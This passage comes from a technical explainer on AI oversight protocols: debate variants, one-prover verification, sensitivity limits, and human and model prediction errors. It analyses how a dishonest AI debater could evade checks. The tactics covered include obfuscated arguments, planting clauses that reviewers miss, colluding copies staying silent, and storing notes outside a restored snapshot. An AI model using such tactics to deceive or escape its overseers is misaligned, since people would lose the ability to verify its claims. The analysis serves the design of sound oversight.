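Suppose M first asks people which of 1,000 studies are flawed, then asks further questions about the remaining studies. To confirm that M would ask a given second-stage question, the verifier needs the first-stage answers that determine it, but it has checked only a sample of those answers. If the sample is likely to miss 10 wrong answers, the prover has more than 10²³ lists with that many errors to choose from. It can choose one after learning which second-stage questions the verifier will check.

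Checksums remove this choice. Before the sampling starts, the prover sends a short summary of the list for each stage. If one wrong answer could go undetected, the count of "yes" answers and the sum of their positions are enough for a list of yes-or-no answers. Two lists that each differ from the true one in at most one place differ from each other in at most two places. Any such difference changes the count or the sum, so at most one of the possible lists matches the checksum. In general, 2r numbers are enough for r wrong answers.

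The verifier then works backwards from the last stage. For each stage, the prover shows that the sampled questions follow from the earlier lists and that those lists match their checksums. The first-stage questions depend only on the input, so the verifier can check them with an ordinary proof.

Errors can add up across stages, so the protocol divides the permitted fraction ε equally among the stages. The early stages then need stricter checks. With five stages, the verifier asks people roughly 11 times as many questions as with one, ignoring smaller factors.

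### When the oracle is a polynomial

In their second case, Chen and colleagues replace the robustness assumption with a requirement that the oracle itself be a polynomial of low degree. The verifier can also query this polynomial at points that don't correspond to real questions, which supplies the value that sum-check was missing.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. G(i) gives M's ith question, and F(i) should equal O(G(i)), the oracle's answer. The prover shows that M accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, learns G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries O once to check whether O(G(u)) equals F(u).

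Suppose O(z) = z² and the ith question is 2i + 1. Then F(i) should be 4i² + 4i + 1. If the prover changes one answer and still commits to a polynomial of degree 2, its F agrees with the true one at no more than two points. With arithmetic modulo 101, a random u exposes the lie at least 98% of the time.

A single query is enough here because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because it requires two oracles that differ in very few places.

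Human judgement isn't a polynomial, and a lawyer can't answer a question about a clause that doesn't exist. The method suits databases better because a standard construction extends any table of bits to a low-degree polynomial. But the verifier then needs a trustworthy source for the polynomial's values, each of which can depend on the whole table. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

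### What the protocols cost

In the table, n is the input length, ℓ is the number of questions M asks, D is the length of the longest chain of steps in M's circuit, and d is the number of stages. The entries leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of a question. The last row describes a later protocol by Guan and colleagues.

| Assumption | Secure against | Questions to people | Verifier's time | Rounds |
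|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed by the input | Any prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, d stages of questions | Any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | n | Logarithmic |
| Robust, with rewinding | Any prover the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | 1/ε + n, after preparation | Logarithmic |

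The first two protocols save human labour but not necessarily computation. If M asks a million questions, the chain has 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, then εℓD is 10 million, ten times the number of questions. The transcript debate requires far less work from the judge, but at least one debater has to be honest.

Guan and colleagues avoid both the hash tree and the large running time by relying on the developer's control of the prover's computer. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI model once the model has finalized its list. It restores the snapshot before each question about the list, so the model can't adjust an answer based on earlier questions. This is similar to questioning separate copies in cross-examination. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, such as an outside file.

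The protocol was tested on 50 images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels, and M took a majority vote over between 256 and 67 million such guesses. The verifier made a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries at every vote size, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. On the largest votes, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to count the votes directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

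The researchers had selected images for which at least an eighth of the guesses could change without affecting the result, so the experiment doesn't show how many real tasks are robust enough. Chen and colleagues list this as a question for future work. The experiment supports the number of queries given in the table but not the verifier's time, because the implementation arranges the prover's data differently from the theorem, which makes its verifier's time grow with the square root of the length of the computation's record.

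### Whether debate needs a truthful debater

Chen and colleagues object most to debate's need for a truthful debater, because this condition depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any of the models.

Unlike many forms of debate, doubly efficient debate does not require both models to be equally able, because its honest strategy must succeed against any opponent. But B must be able to run M and predict the lawyers' answers. If A can word a clause so that B mispredicts the lawyers' reaction, A's greater skill still matters.

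The definition of doubly efficient debate also doesn't assume that either model is inclined to tell the truth. It requires an honest strategy that the debater has enough compute to carry out, and the payoffs reward the side that uses it. For questions that M can settle, the theorem proves that an honest debater can refute any lie with a polynomial amount of computation, which the 2018 paper left as an empirical question.

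However, rewarding honesty doesn't guarantee it. Two copies of a model might overlook the same clause, or B might stay silent because training has given it a goal other than winning. In either case, the judge would have nothing to check and would accept the contract. This part of the criticism stands, and it concerns training, which the definition doesn't cover.

The one-prover protocols don't have this weakness, because their soundness doesn't depend on the prover's goals. In the medical review, 459 checks would stop a false conclusion roughly 99% of the time even if every AI system involved colluded, provided none of them could break the hash function.

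When one error can decide the verdict, the impossibility theorem implies that the company needs B. When scattered errors would not change the verdict, the company can do without B, or it can hold a debate and also have people check a random sample of A's transcript. The sample would probably expose widespread false answers that both debaters had let pass.

Both approaches require someone to write M down. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a verifier could check a task without a description of the correct procedure.

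## Arguments too long to write out

In doubly efficient debate, A writes out M's whole run, and the one-prover protocols require a list of every query M makes to people. Neither approach works if the full argument is too long for any AI system to produce.

Suppose an argument forms a tree. Each claim rests on q more specific claims, and after d levels the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. The bottom level then has q^d claims. Li and colleagues point out that doubly efficient debate could settle the whole argument by asking a person one question, but the debaters would need about q^d time. With q = 99, three levels give 970,299 claims at the bottom and five levels give 9.5 billion.

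### Expanding only the disputed step

An AI system may know the answer without going through the tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore adds to the 2023 model a second oracle, which represents what the debaters have learned. It answers some questions that people cannot judge directly, and it can answer "I don't know". A known procedure can break each of its answers into steps that people can judge, but this takes much longer.

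Suppose A solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 steps to justify to people. The full argument then has a million steps. In a recursive debate, A writes out only its original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that justify whichever step B disputes, for a total of 2,000.

An obfuscated argument eliminates this reduction in computation. If A fills its first 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can check, B has to expand them all to find the false one.

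The post suggests that B could expose such a bluff with a planted question. In the factoring debate, B could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of A whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. B knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy cannot answer correctly, B may continue the debate on the planted question instead of one of A's steps.

B must be able to plant an answer, and A must be unable to tell a question with a planted answer from a real one. Some puzzles based on hash functions fail the first condition. If the puzzle is to find a string that produces one fixed hash, B can't plant an answer without solving the puzzle. If the required hash can vary, B can choose the string first and then compute its hash.

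A reader objected that the fresh copy of A could say "I don't know". According to the reply, this would count against A only if the planted question were about as hard as the real ones, and nobody knew how to make that condition precise.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, A breaks the main claim into sub-claims and B estimates the probability that each is true, so B doesn't have to find the false one. A then picks a sub-claim and says whether B's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge. A gains if B's estimate was wrong in the direction A named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. At each level, A can also be rewarded for predicting how B's new estimates will contradict its earlier one.

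Suppose one of A's ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. If A picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. A can profit only if it knows more than B about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any A, some B can give figures that A can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. B's computation consists mostly of calls to A. The number of calls doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are, but it includes a factor of at least 2^(2q), about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for q = 99, so A must use only a few sub-claims at a time.

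The proof shows that a suitable B exists but gives no practical way to find it. The proof starts with arbitrary figures and corrects them whenever A could distinguish them from the true ones. Each correction uses the true answers, which may take exponential computation to obtain. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good B.

An honest A also needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small errors in B's probabilities. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 sub-claims that must all hold. B can insist that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be false. B then gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but gives the main claim no chance of being true.

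In the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the main theorem, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the individual figures change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes had read the first version as requiring errors to shrink as they move up the tree, which would exclude any proof in which every step must be right. The new version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the average reward guaranteed to an honest A shrinks accordingly, to 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 for ρ = 4 and d = 3.

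Only the honest A needs stability. B can still defeat a false claim, on average, when A's argument for it is fragile.

### Choosing a sub-claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same kind of argument without requiring B to estimate any probabilities. Their example is an AI system that has done social science research and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. People would accept the claim if most papers in the field were correct and supported the assumption.

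Suppose A says that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support the assumption. If most of the 99 do not, then at most 49 do, so A is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If B picks one of the 66 at random, B has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a lie.

If A instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie could decide the vote, and B would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. The protocol therefore lets B reject arguments that are too sensitive to a few errors. Before the debate, the designer fixes a limit on sensitivity, ρ, and a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, which here is a majority vote. A states its answer to the main question, and each level then goes as follows:

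1. A breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the rule applied to these answers does not give A's answer to the current claim, A loses.
2. B computes how sensitive the rule is to errors in A's answers. If the result is above ρ, A loses.
3. B picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same computation. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and A has to defend the answer it gave.

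After d levels, the judge puts the remaining claim to a person. A wins if the person's answer matches A's, and otherwise B wins.

The designer also has to make sure that A breaks claims down properly. If A could choose which papers to list, it could leave out most of those that disagree and still give only true answers. The rule must reject such a list. The proofs assume that whenever the rule accepts a breakdown, correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the main claim.

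### Fractional block sensitivity

The protocol measures sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many input bits an algorithm must read to compute a function. Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan introduced it, according to Kulkarni and Tal's *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2016).

Let f be the rule and z the list of A's answers. A set S of positions in the list is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in S, and no others, changes the output of f. In the example, reversing any 17 of the 66 supporting answers leaves only 49, so any such 17 form a sensitive block. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is

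fbs_z(f) = max Σ_S w_S, where w_S ≥ 0 and the blocks containing any one position have total weight at most 1.

The same number is also the solution to a second problem, which puts weights on positions instead of blocks:

fbs_z(f) = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 and the positions in every sensitive block have total weight at least 1.

Both problems are linear programs, which maximize or minimize a sum subject to limits on other sums. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing weight into the blocks and the second as hitting every block. B picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ, where the tᵢ are the weights from the second problem.

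B can give each of the 66 supporting answers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 answers no weight. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting answers, so its weight is at least 1. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. No smaller total is possible, because spreading weight equally over all the blocks of 17 in the first problem gives the same total. For a large vote that splits exactly two to one, the value is (2/3) / (1/6) = 4.

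If all q sub-claims must hold and A says they do, reversing any one answer changes the output. Each position is then a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total weight is q.

| Rule | A's answers | Fewest errors that change the output | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 99 of 99 true | 1 of 99 | 99 |
| Majority | 50 of 99 true | 1 of 50 | 50 |
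| Majority | 66 of 99 true | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 99 of 99 true | 50 of 99 | 1.98 |
| One is enough | 99 of 99 true | 99 of 99 | 1 |

Sensitivity depends on A's answers as well as the rule. If A says a contract is bad because clause 7,214 is unacceptable, only one answer supports that conclusion, so the sensitivity is 1. If A says all 10,000 clauses are acceptable, the sensitivity is 10,000.

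For a simple vote, B can work out the weights by hand. A rule with 99 sub-claims that lacks a vote's symmetry could have close to 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks, and B would need a shortcut to solve the linear program. The judge also has to check any objection that an argument is too sensitive, or a dishonest B could win with a false one. B can prove its objection by giving block weights that satisfy the first problem's constraints and add up to more than ρ.

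### Why a false claim is caught with probability at least ρ^(−d)

Suppose A defends a false claim and passes both checks at the current level. Let S be the set of sub-claims that A answered wrongly.

- S contains at least one sub-claim. If all of A's answers were correct, the rule would give the correct answer to the current claim, which differs from A's.
- S is a sensitive block, because reversing the answers in S makes them all correct and so changes the output of the rule.
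- The positions in S therefore have a total weight of at least 1, while all q positions together have a total weight of at most ρ.
- B's random choice falls in S with probability at least 1/ρ.

When this happens, A has to defend another false claim one level down. The same reasoning applies there, so after d levels A is still defending a false claim, or has already lost, with probability at least 1/ρ multiplied by itself d times. At the bottom, a person's answer contradicts A. Therefore

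Pr[A loses] ≥ ρ^(−d).

Ordinary software could play B's part, because B needs only the rule and A's stated answers and doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false.

If the claim is true, an honest A answers every sub-claim correctly and always wins, as long as its argument stays within the limit. A must be able to answer any sub-claim that comes up, but it only has to write out the ones on the path the debate follows.

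### What the saving is worth

Suppose every claim about a paper rests on 99 more specific claims in the same way, and each of those on another 99. With a limit of ρ = 4, B catches a false main claim in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates, on average. An honest A never loses if people's answers are consistent, so the judge can reject the main claim after A loses once. The table shows how many debates give a 99% chance of catching a lie.

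| | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claims at the bottom, 99^d | 970,299 | 9.5 billion |
| Guaranteed chance of a catch per debate | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Debates for a 99% chance of a catch | 293 | 4,714 |
| Sub-claims A writes in those debates | 87,021 | 2.3 million |
| Sub-claims A writes in doubly efficient debate | 980,199 | 9.6 billion |
| Human answers in those debates | 293 | 4,714 |
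| Human answers in doubly efficient debate | 1 | 1 |

With three levels, A writes about a tenth as much as in doubly efficient debate, but the judge needs 293 human answers instead of one. At five minutes per answer and $500 an hour, the answers cost about $12,000. With five levels they cost $196,000, but doubly efficient debate would require A to write 9.6 billion sub-claims.

A developer who is training A could run one debate per question instead of hundreds. A would still do better on average by being honest, but a lying A could win 63 times out of 64, so the training signal would be weak.

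The contract is better suited to doubly efficient debate. All 10,000 of its clauses must be acceptable, so an argument that they are has a sensitivity of 10,000. If only one clause were bad, B would pick it once in 10,000 debates.

A sensitivity limit of 2 or more doesn't help B catch the factoring lie. A's claim that neither half of a range contains a factor has a sensitivity of 2, so over 1,024 levels B's guaranteed chance of catching the lie is only 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. If the limit is below 2, A loses at the first step, but so does an honest A who argues the same way about a prime number.

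### Finding stable arguments

The limit also excludes some honest arguments about evidence. With ρ = 4, A needs at least 66 of 99 papers to support the assumption. If only 60 do, the sensitivity is 60/11, about 5.5, and A loses despite having a majority. Raising the limit to 6 would let A win, but the guaranteed chance of catching a lie over three levels would fall from 1 in 64 to 1 in 216.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest building stable arguments from many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Suppose 99 papers each look sound when read alone, but all rely on the same biased questionnaire. A can report every answer truthfully and still reach a false conclusion, and B has no false answer to challenge.

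Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so voting doesn't suit them. The same paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and leave only the less exact claims to the debate. A software engineer can make the argument for a piece of code more stable by supplying many tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

No one yet knows how often people or AI systems can find stable arguments. In the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, but didn't think the new theory should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims down. Irving replied that more experiments with people were needed, and that most later studies had been too small to detect the problem.

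### A fixed strategy or a reply to each opponent

An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so both protocols accept the same arguments. The protocols differ in how much B's strategy depends on A's.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and gives the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that does best against such replies. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower who sees the leader's move always wins, although no single move beats all three options.

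In prover-estimator debate, A leads and B follows. B's estimates only need to contain no errors that the current A can detect, and A may learn to detect more with further training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating B several times for each update to A. Their guarantee is an average over questions, so A may still give false answers to a small share of them.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, B's strategy is a fixed calculation that works against every A and on every question. This also matters when A is more capable than B. Irving said in the 2025 discussion that prover-estimator debate requires B to know what A knows, and that a much stronger A could steer the argument in ways B can't defend against. Random choice avoids this weakness because A's skill doesn't change the weights.

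Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, but B's prescribed strategy of picking a sub-claim at random guarantees only a minimum chance of catching an error. If B can see which sub-claim is false, it does better by choosing that one, and training would reward this. But if B relied entirely on its own judgement, it would lose the guarantee, since A could put its errors where B never looks. A developer could preserve the guarantee by having software choose at random in a fixed share of debates.

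### Why no checker can do much better

Random choice may seem a crude way for B to argue, but Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer B could not do much better with the same tree. They let an honest B and the judge work together as one checker, which sees the whole tree and may question A as much as it likes. If every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least

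(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

answers about bottom-level claims to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε.

This count includes both B's predictions and the judge's questions to people. Doubly efficient debate is consistent with this count, because the judge asks one question, and only after B has made a prediction about every claim.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the main claim in the tree of papers is true and every vote in the tree splits 66 to 33. Choose at random 17 of the 66 sub-claims that support the main claim, then 17 of the 66 that support each of those, and do the same at the third level. Reversing the 17³ = 4,913 answers chosen at the bottom makes the main claim false. Each of the 970,299 answers is chosen with probability at most (17/66)³, or about 1 in 59.

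A can behave as if the claim were still true, as in the impossibility proof for a lone prover, so the checker can detect a difference only by asking about one of the reversed answers. With m questions, the chance of this is at most about m/59. The checker therefore needs at least 58 answers to be right 99% of the time. The protocol's 293 debates use about five times as many.

Two older lines of work lead to similar bounds. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* studies a verifier who checks a claimed input by reading a few of its bits at random. Kulkarni and Tal note that the number of bits this verifier needs matches fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) studies functions whose inputs are the outputs of other functions. Under fairly general conditions,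 a closely related measure multiplies from level to level, which produces the power of d.

The bound applies to a fixed tree whose bottom-level questions are all different. A might find another way to break down the same claim that has a smaller ρ and so would take fewer answers to check.

The proof also treats human judgement as a black box. It can reverse any set of answers, so one answer gives the checker no information about the others. But real judgements follow patterns. A person who rejects one paper for a statistical error will probably reject others with the same error, and a B that understood this could search more efficiently. Methods like those behind IP = PSPACE would require reading the code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible, but they hope that some weaker departure from the black box might still help.

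Another approach would use B's own knowledge. B may be able to answer the same sub-claims as A, but the random protocol ignores this. Barnes would like rules that distinguish arguments in which the debaters could locate any flaw from those in which they couldn't. Mathematicians can often judge quickly whether a step in a proof is sound, but nobody can quickly identify which interval contains a factor of a large number. Such rules could accept a long, fragile argument whose flaws the debaters would recognise, without also accepting the factoring lie, but nobody has found any yet.

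## Errors in human judgement and in the debaters' predictions of it

Every debate protocol described so far treats people's answers as the standard of correctness. The stochastic oracle allows for random noise in those answers, which averages out over a large enough sample, but systematic error does not. Suppose a clause contains a trap that depends on an obscure court ruling, and 90% of lawyers miss it. Asking more lawyers would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but the majority answer would still be wrong.

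The theorems still hold in this case. They guarantee that the debate tends to reach the same verdict as M, but M also relies on the lawyers, so it accepts the trap too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 outline of what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, therefore separately assumes that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

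### Ten misjudged steps in 10,000

Suppose all 10,000 clauses of the supply contract are sound, but every lawyer would wrongly reject ten of them, such as price formulas that look one-sided until someone works through the arithmetic. A truthfully records that all 10,000 clauses are acceptable. If the judge checked one clause at random, A would lose one time in 1,000. But B chooses the clause, and the theorem assumes that B can predict the lawyers' answers. B therefore names one of the ten, the lawyer rejects it, and A loses every time.

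Even if B knows only that the ten clauses lawyers misjudge are among a certain group of 50, it can pick one of the 50 at random and win 20% of the time, which is 200 times the error rate. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict doesn't help, because B can name the same clause again.

Errors in the other direction help a dishonest A. If lawyers overlook a certain kind of trap, A can write one into the contract. If B then names that clause, the lawyer approves it and B loses. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect a similar problem when AI agents do safety research, because optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

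Honest play, in the formal sense, means running M with the lawyers' answers, including their mistakes. The truthful A in the first example was therefore not playing honestly, since M rejects the contract when run that way. The rules reward A for reproducing people's mistakes even when they don't change M's verdict. Suppose M instead took a majority over 10,000 answers, and ten mistakes were too few to matter. A would win if it recorded those mistakes as people would make them, but would still lose if it recorded the correct answers, because B could point to one of the ten.

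### Random and arbitrary sets of errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this problem open in 2023. They asked whether debate could still verify some computations if the oracle erred on a limited but arbitrary set of questions, or if it gave arbitrary wrong answers to a randomly selected set.

Random errors are much easier to handle. M can query human judgement on each clause in three wordings and take the majority answer. If people misjudge each wording 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, they get at least two of the three wrong for about three clauses in a million. A contract of 10,000 clauses then has a 97% chance of no misjudged clause. But if the errors can fall anywhere, the same misconception may affect all three wordings.

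### Irving's proposal

In 2025 Irving proposed changing the debate to withstand some systematic errors. The existing theory leaves M to deal with them, by asking different questions that avoid people's mistakes. Irving thought this was a lot to ask. The proposal starts from a simpler procedure, N, which would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. The developer can then either build a more robust M from N and run the old debate, or add a new rule:

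1. B chooses a classifier that marks some questions as misjudged.
2. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. When N asks people a marked question, B may replace their answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors in any fraction ε of the answers. This is close to the robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use for a single prover.

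The contract has no such argument when ε is 0.001 and μ gives all of N's questions equal weight. B may overturn ten of the 10,000 answers, and overturning one is enough to reject the contract. As with a single prover, asking more questions about each clause doesn't help, because B may then overturn more answers too. A contract of this length is safe from B only if ε is below roughly 1 in 20,000, regardless of how many questions N asks per clause. A 66-to-33 majority among 99 papers is much more robust, since it still holds after any 16 errors.

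The classifier must cover every possible question, so B can't write it out. Irving would instead ask a saved snapshot of B whether each question is marked, restoring the snapshot each time as in the rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues. Sampling questions from μ would show whether the snapshot marks too many. However, the snapshot must already have worked out which mistakes could matter, and this could be very hard. Irving had no way to build up the classifier gradually during the debate, because different branches of an argument can ask overlapping questions. It is also unclear what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computation, since they can then use only sets of errors that an efficient classifier can describe.

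The proposal also leaves open whether μ describes the questions people normally face or the questions that trained debaters end up asking them. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that make up less than a fraction ε of the normal ones. People could then be right 99.9% of the time in ordinary life but wrong on every question in the debate.

One reader pointed out that B may also become too powerful if μ is very broad. Suppose μ covers all legal questions, and fewer than 0.1% of them concern supply contracts. With ε at 0.001, B could overturn every answer about the contract, and an honest A would always lose.

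The same reader asked how an experiment could establish ε for questions whose right answers nobody knows. One suggestion in reply was to compare people's usual answers with those of larger, more expert teams given more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. This second method would show how much error the task can tolerate, but not how often people err. Experiments without AI could at least reveal some common mistakes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed in 2019 that people play the AI systems, because problems with human judgement may appear only in realistic discussions, such as those about values.

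### Whether considered judgement is reliable enough

Some critics doubt that people's judgement is good enough for any such protocol, even after long reflection. In the discussion of the 2025 safety case sketch, one argued that debates would raise questions unlike any people had considered before, which they would have to answer by philosophical reasoning. The critic argued that such reasoning is slow and depends on which arguments people meet first, and that people who have accepted a bad argument are hard to talk out of it. Another critic asked whether even an ideal debate would find the truth, since a reasonable judge's answers might combine into an absurd conclusion across an enormous argument.

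Irving broadly agreed with the worry about unfamiliar questions, and suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions become too different from those people usually answer well. Developers could also formalise part of a subject and have people check the definitions on familiar cases. Later debates would then rely on those definitions instead of new human judgements.

The first critic replied that formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked good at first but later proved flawed. The response compared them to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but reliable within tested limits. A debater could argue that a question lies outside those limits, even if nobody can explain the better theory to the judge. The developer would then have to do without some answers that the AI systems have. This is acceptable only if nobody needs the better theory,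 for example to keep up with a competitor.

Another reply distinguished questions with a true answer that takes a lot of work to find from questions, such as many in ethics, that people can settle only by deliberating about what they want. On this view, settling the second kind is important but does not test whether debate works. These replies defend a narrower use of debate, on subjects where we have independent reason to trust people's judgement.

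### What a wrong prediction does to the guarantees

The theorems assume that both debaters have access to the true oracle, but a real debater has only its own predictions of what people will say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

With consistent judgement, even rare prediction errors can break both guarantees. Suppose a debater predicts the lawyers' answer correctly for 99.9% of the clauses in a 10,000-clause contract. Even if lawyers would accept the whole contract, an honest A will make about ten mistakes in recording their answers, and its chance of making none is about 1 in 22,000. If B predicts better, it can name one of the mistakes and win, so completeness fails.

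Soundness fails because B raises false alarms. Suppose a dishonest A predicts the lawyers perfectly and lies about one clause, while B mispredicts ten others. B's record differs from A's in 11 places. If B names the first difference, as in the proof, it has only a 1 in 11 chance of naming the lie. Since the clauses are judged separately, B could instead name the difference it is most confident about, but this helps only if B tends to be right when it is confident.

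The protocol for noisy judgement also requires very accurate predictions of human judgement. For K = 1, the proof requires A's stated probabilities to be within 1/1200 of the truth. If any of them is off by 1/400, a dishonest B can stop the debate and win more than 98% of the time. If B's predictions are off by more than about 1/300, it will tend to stop the debate over an accurate probability and lose.

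Looser thresholds can help only to a limited extent. Suppose each debater's predictions may be off by up to η, and the judge asks enough people to measure every probability exactly. The judge must then tolerate errors of η, or an honest A could lose. B must tolerate a gap of 2η from its own prediction, so it may accept errors of up to 3η from A. These can change M's probability of outputting "yes" by 3Kη. M accepts a false claim up to a third of the time, so keeping A's chance of winning with a false claim below one half requires η to be less than 1/(18K). That is 5.6 percentage points for K = 1, and 0.8 points for the contract with 101 lawyers per clause.

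If both debaters are copies of one model and share its errors in predicting human judgement, the debate gives the verdict M would reach from the predicted judgements, which may differ from those of real people. Once the debate runs without human judges, nobody corrects these errors.

### How well language models predict people's answers

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, measured almost exactly what the noisy protocol requires. They asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of people would answer "yes" to a question about a text, such as whether it is hate speech. They used 1,000 random items for each of five tasks, and 200 items on which people disagreed strongly. For comparison, they trained two much smaller models directly on human labels.

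The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual share, in percentage points. Each figure is the best result among the models and prompting methods tested.

| Task | Language models, random items | Trained on human labels, random items | Language models, strong disagreement | Trained on human labels, strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 13.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 24.6 |
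| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 23.0 | 26.9 | 18.0 | 9.4 |
| Positive emotion | 20.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 21.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 23.0 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 13.8 |

The smallest gap for a language model, 13.5 points, is about 160 times the error the printed theorem allows and more than twice the 5.6 points that looser thresholds would permit. The gaps are also averages, whereas the theorem requires an accurate prediction at almost every step. On the items with strong disagreement, the actual share always lay between a third and two-thirds. Always answering "50%" would therefore have been off by at most 17 points, and even the best models did little or no better.

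Part of the gap arises because each item has few raters. If people are evenly divided and only five of them answer, a perfect prediction of 50% will differ from the observed share by 19 points on average. Measuring one evenly divided opinion with a typical error of 1/1200 would take about 360,000 people, so no dataset of this kind could show that a debater was accurate enough.

The accuracy of a debater's predictions also depends on how it makes them. In the theorem, it samples many individual answers and averages them. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, asking for the share directly was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same for most general-purpose models. Models trained to reason towards a single verifiable answer did worse than ordinary chat models when people disagreed.

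*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of a group's answers, using 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas and other choices. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. The best model scored 40.8. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when people largely agreed, but made them worse when people were most divided.

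People's answers can be predictable even when they vary. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, had 25 to 30 people rate how likely each of 210 conclusions was. When a new group rated 30 of them, its average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the first group's. Eight reasoning models rarely chose the middle of the scale and almost never varied as much as people did. However, the models were giving their own ratings, not predicting people's.

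Newer and more capable models don't necessarily predict people better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) compared how well models predict the distribution of people's answers. A specialised model had a normalised error of 0.076, while the others, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had errors of 0.125 to 0.164. The three frontier models did worse than the much smaller general model on which the specialised one was based.

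Training on human answers often brings a model's answers closer to people's. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four general models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. The models' labels differed from people's by 0.45 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.30 for a small model trained on the same kind of data. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) trained a small correction to a model's internal activations. This reduced the average distance from people's ratings across 14 benchmarks from 0.565 to 0.352 on a related measure.

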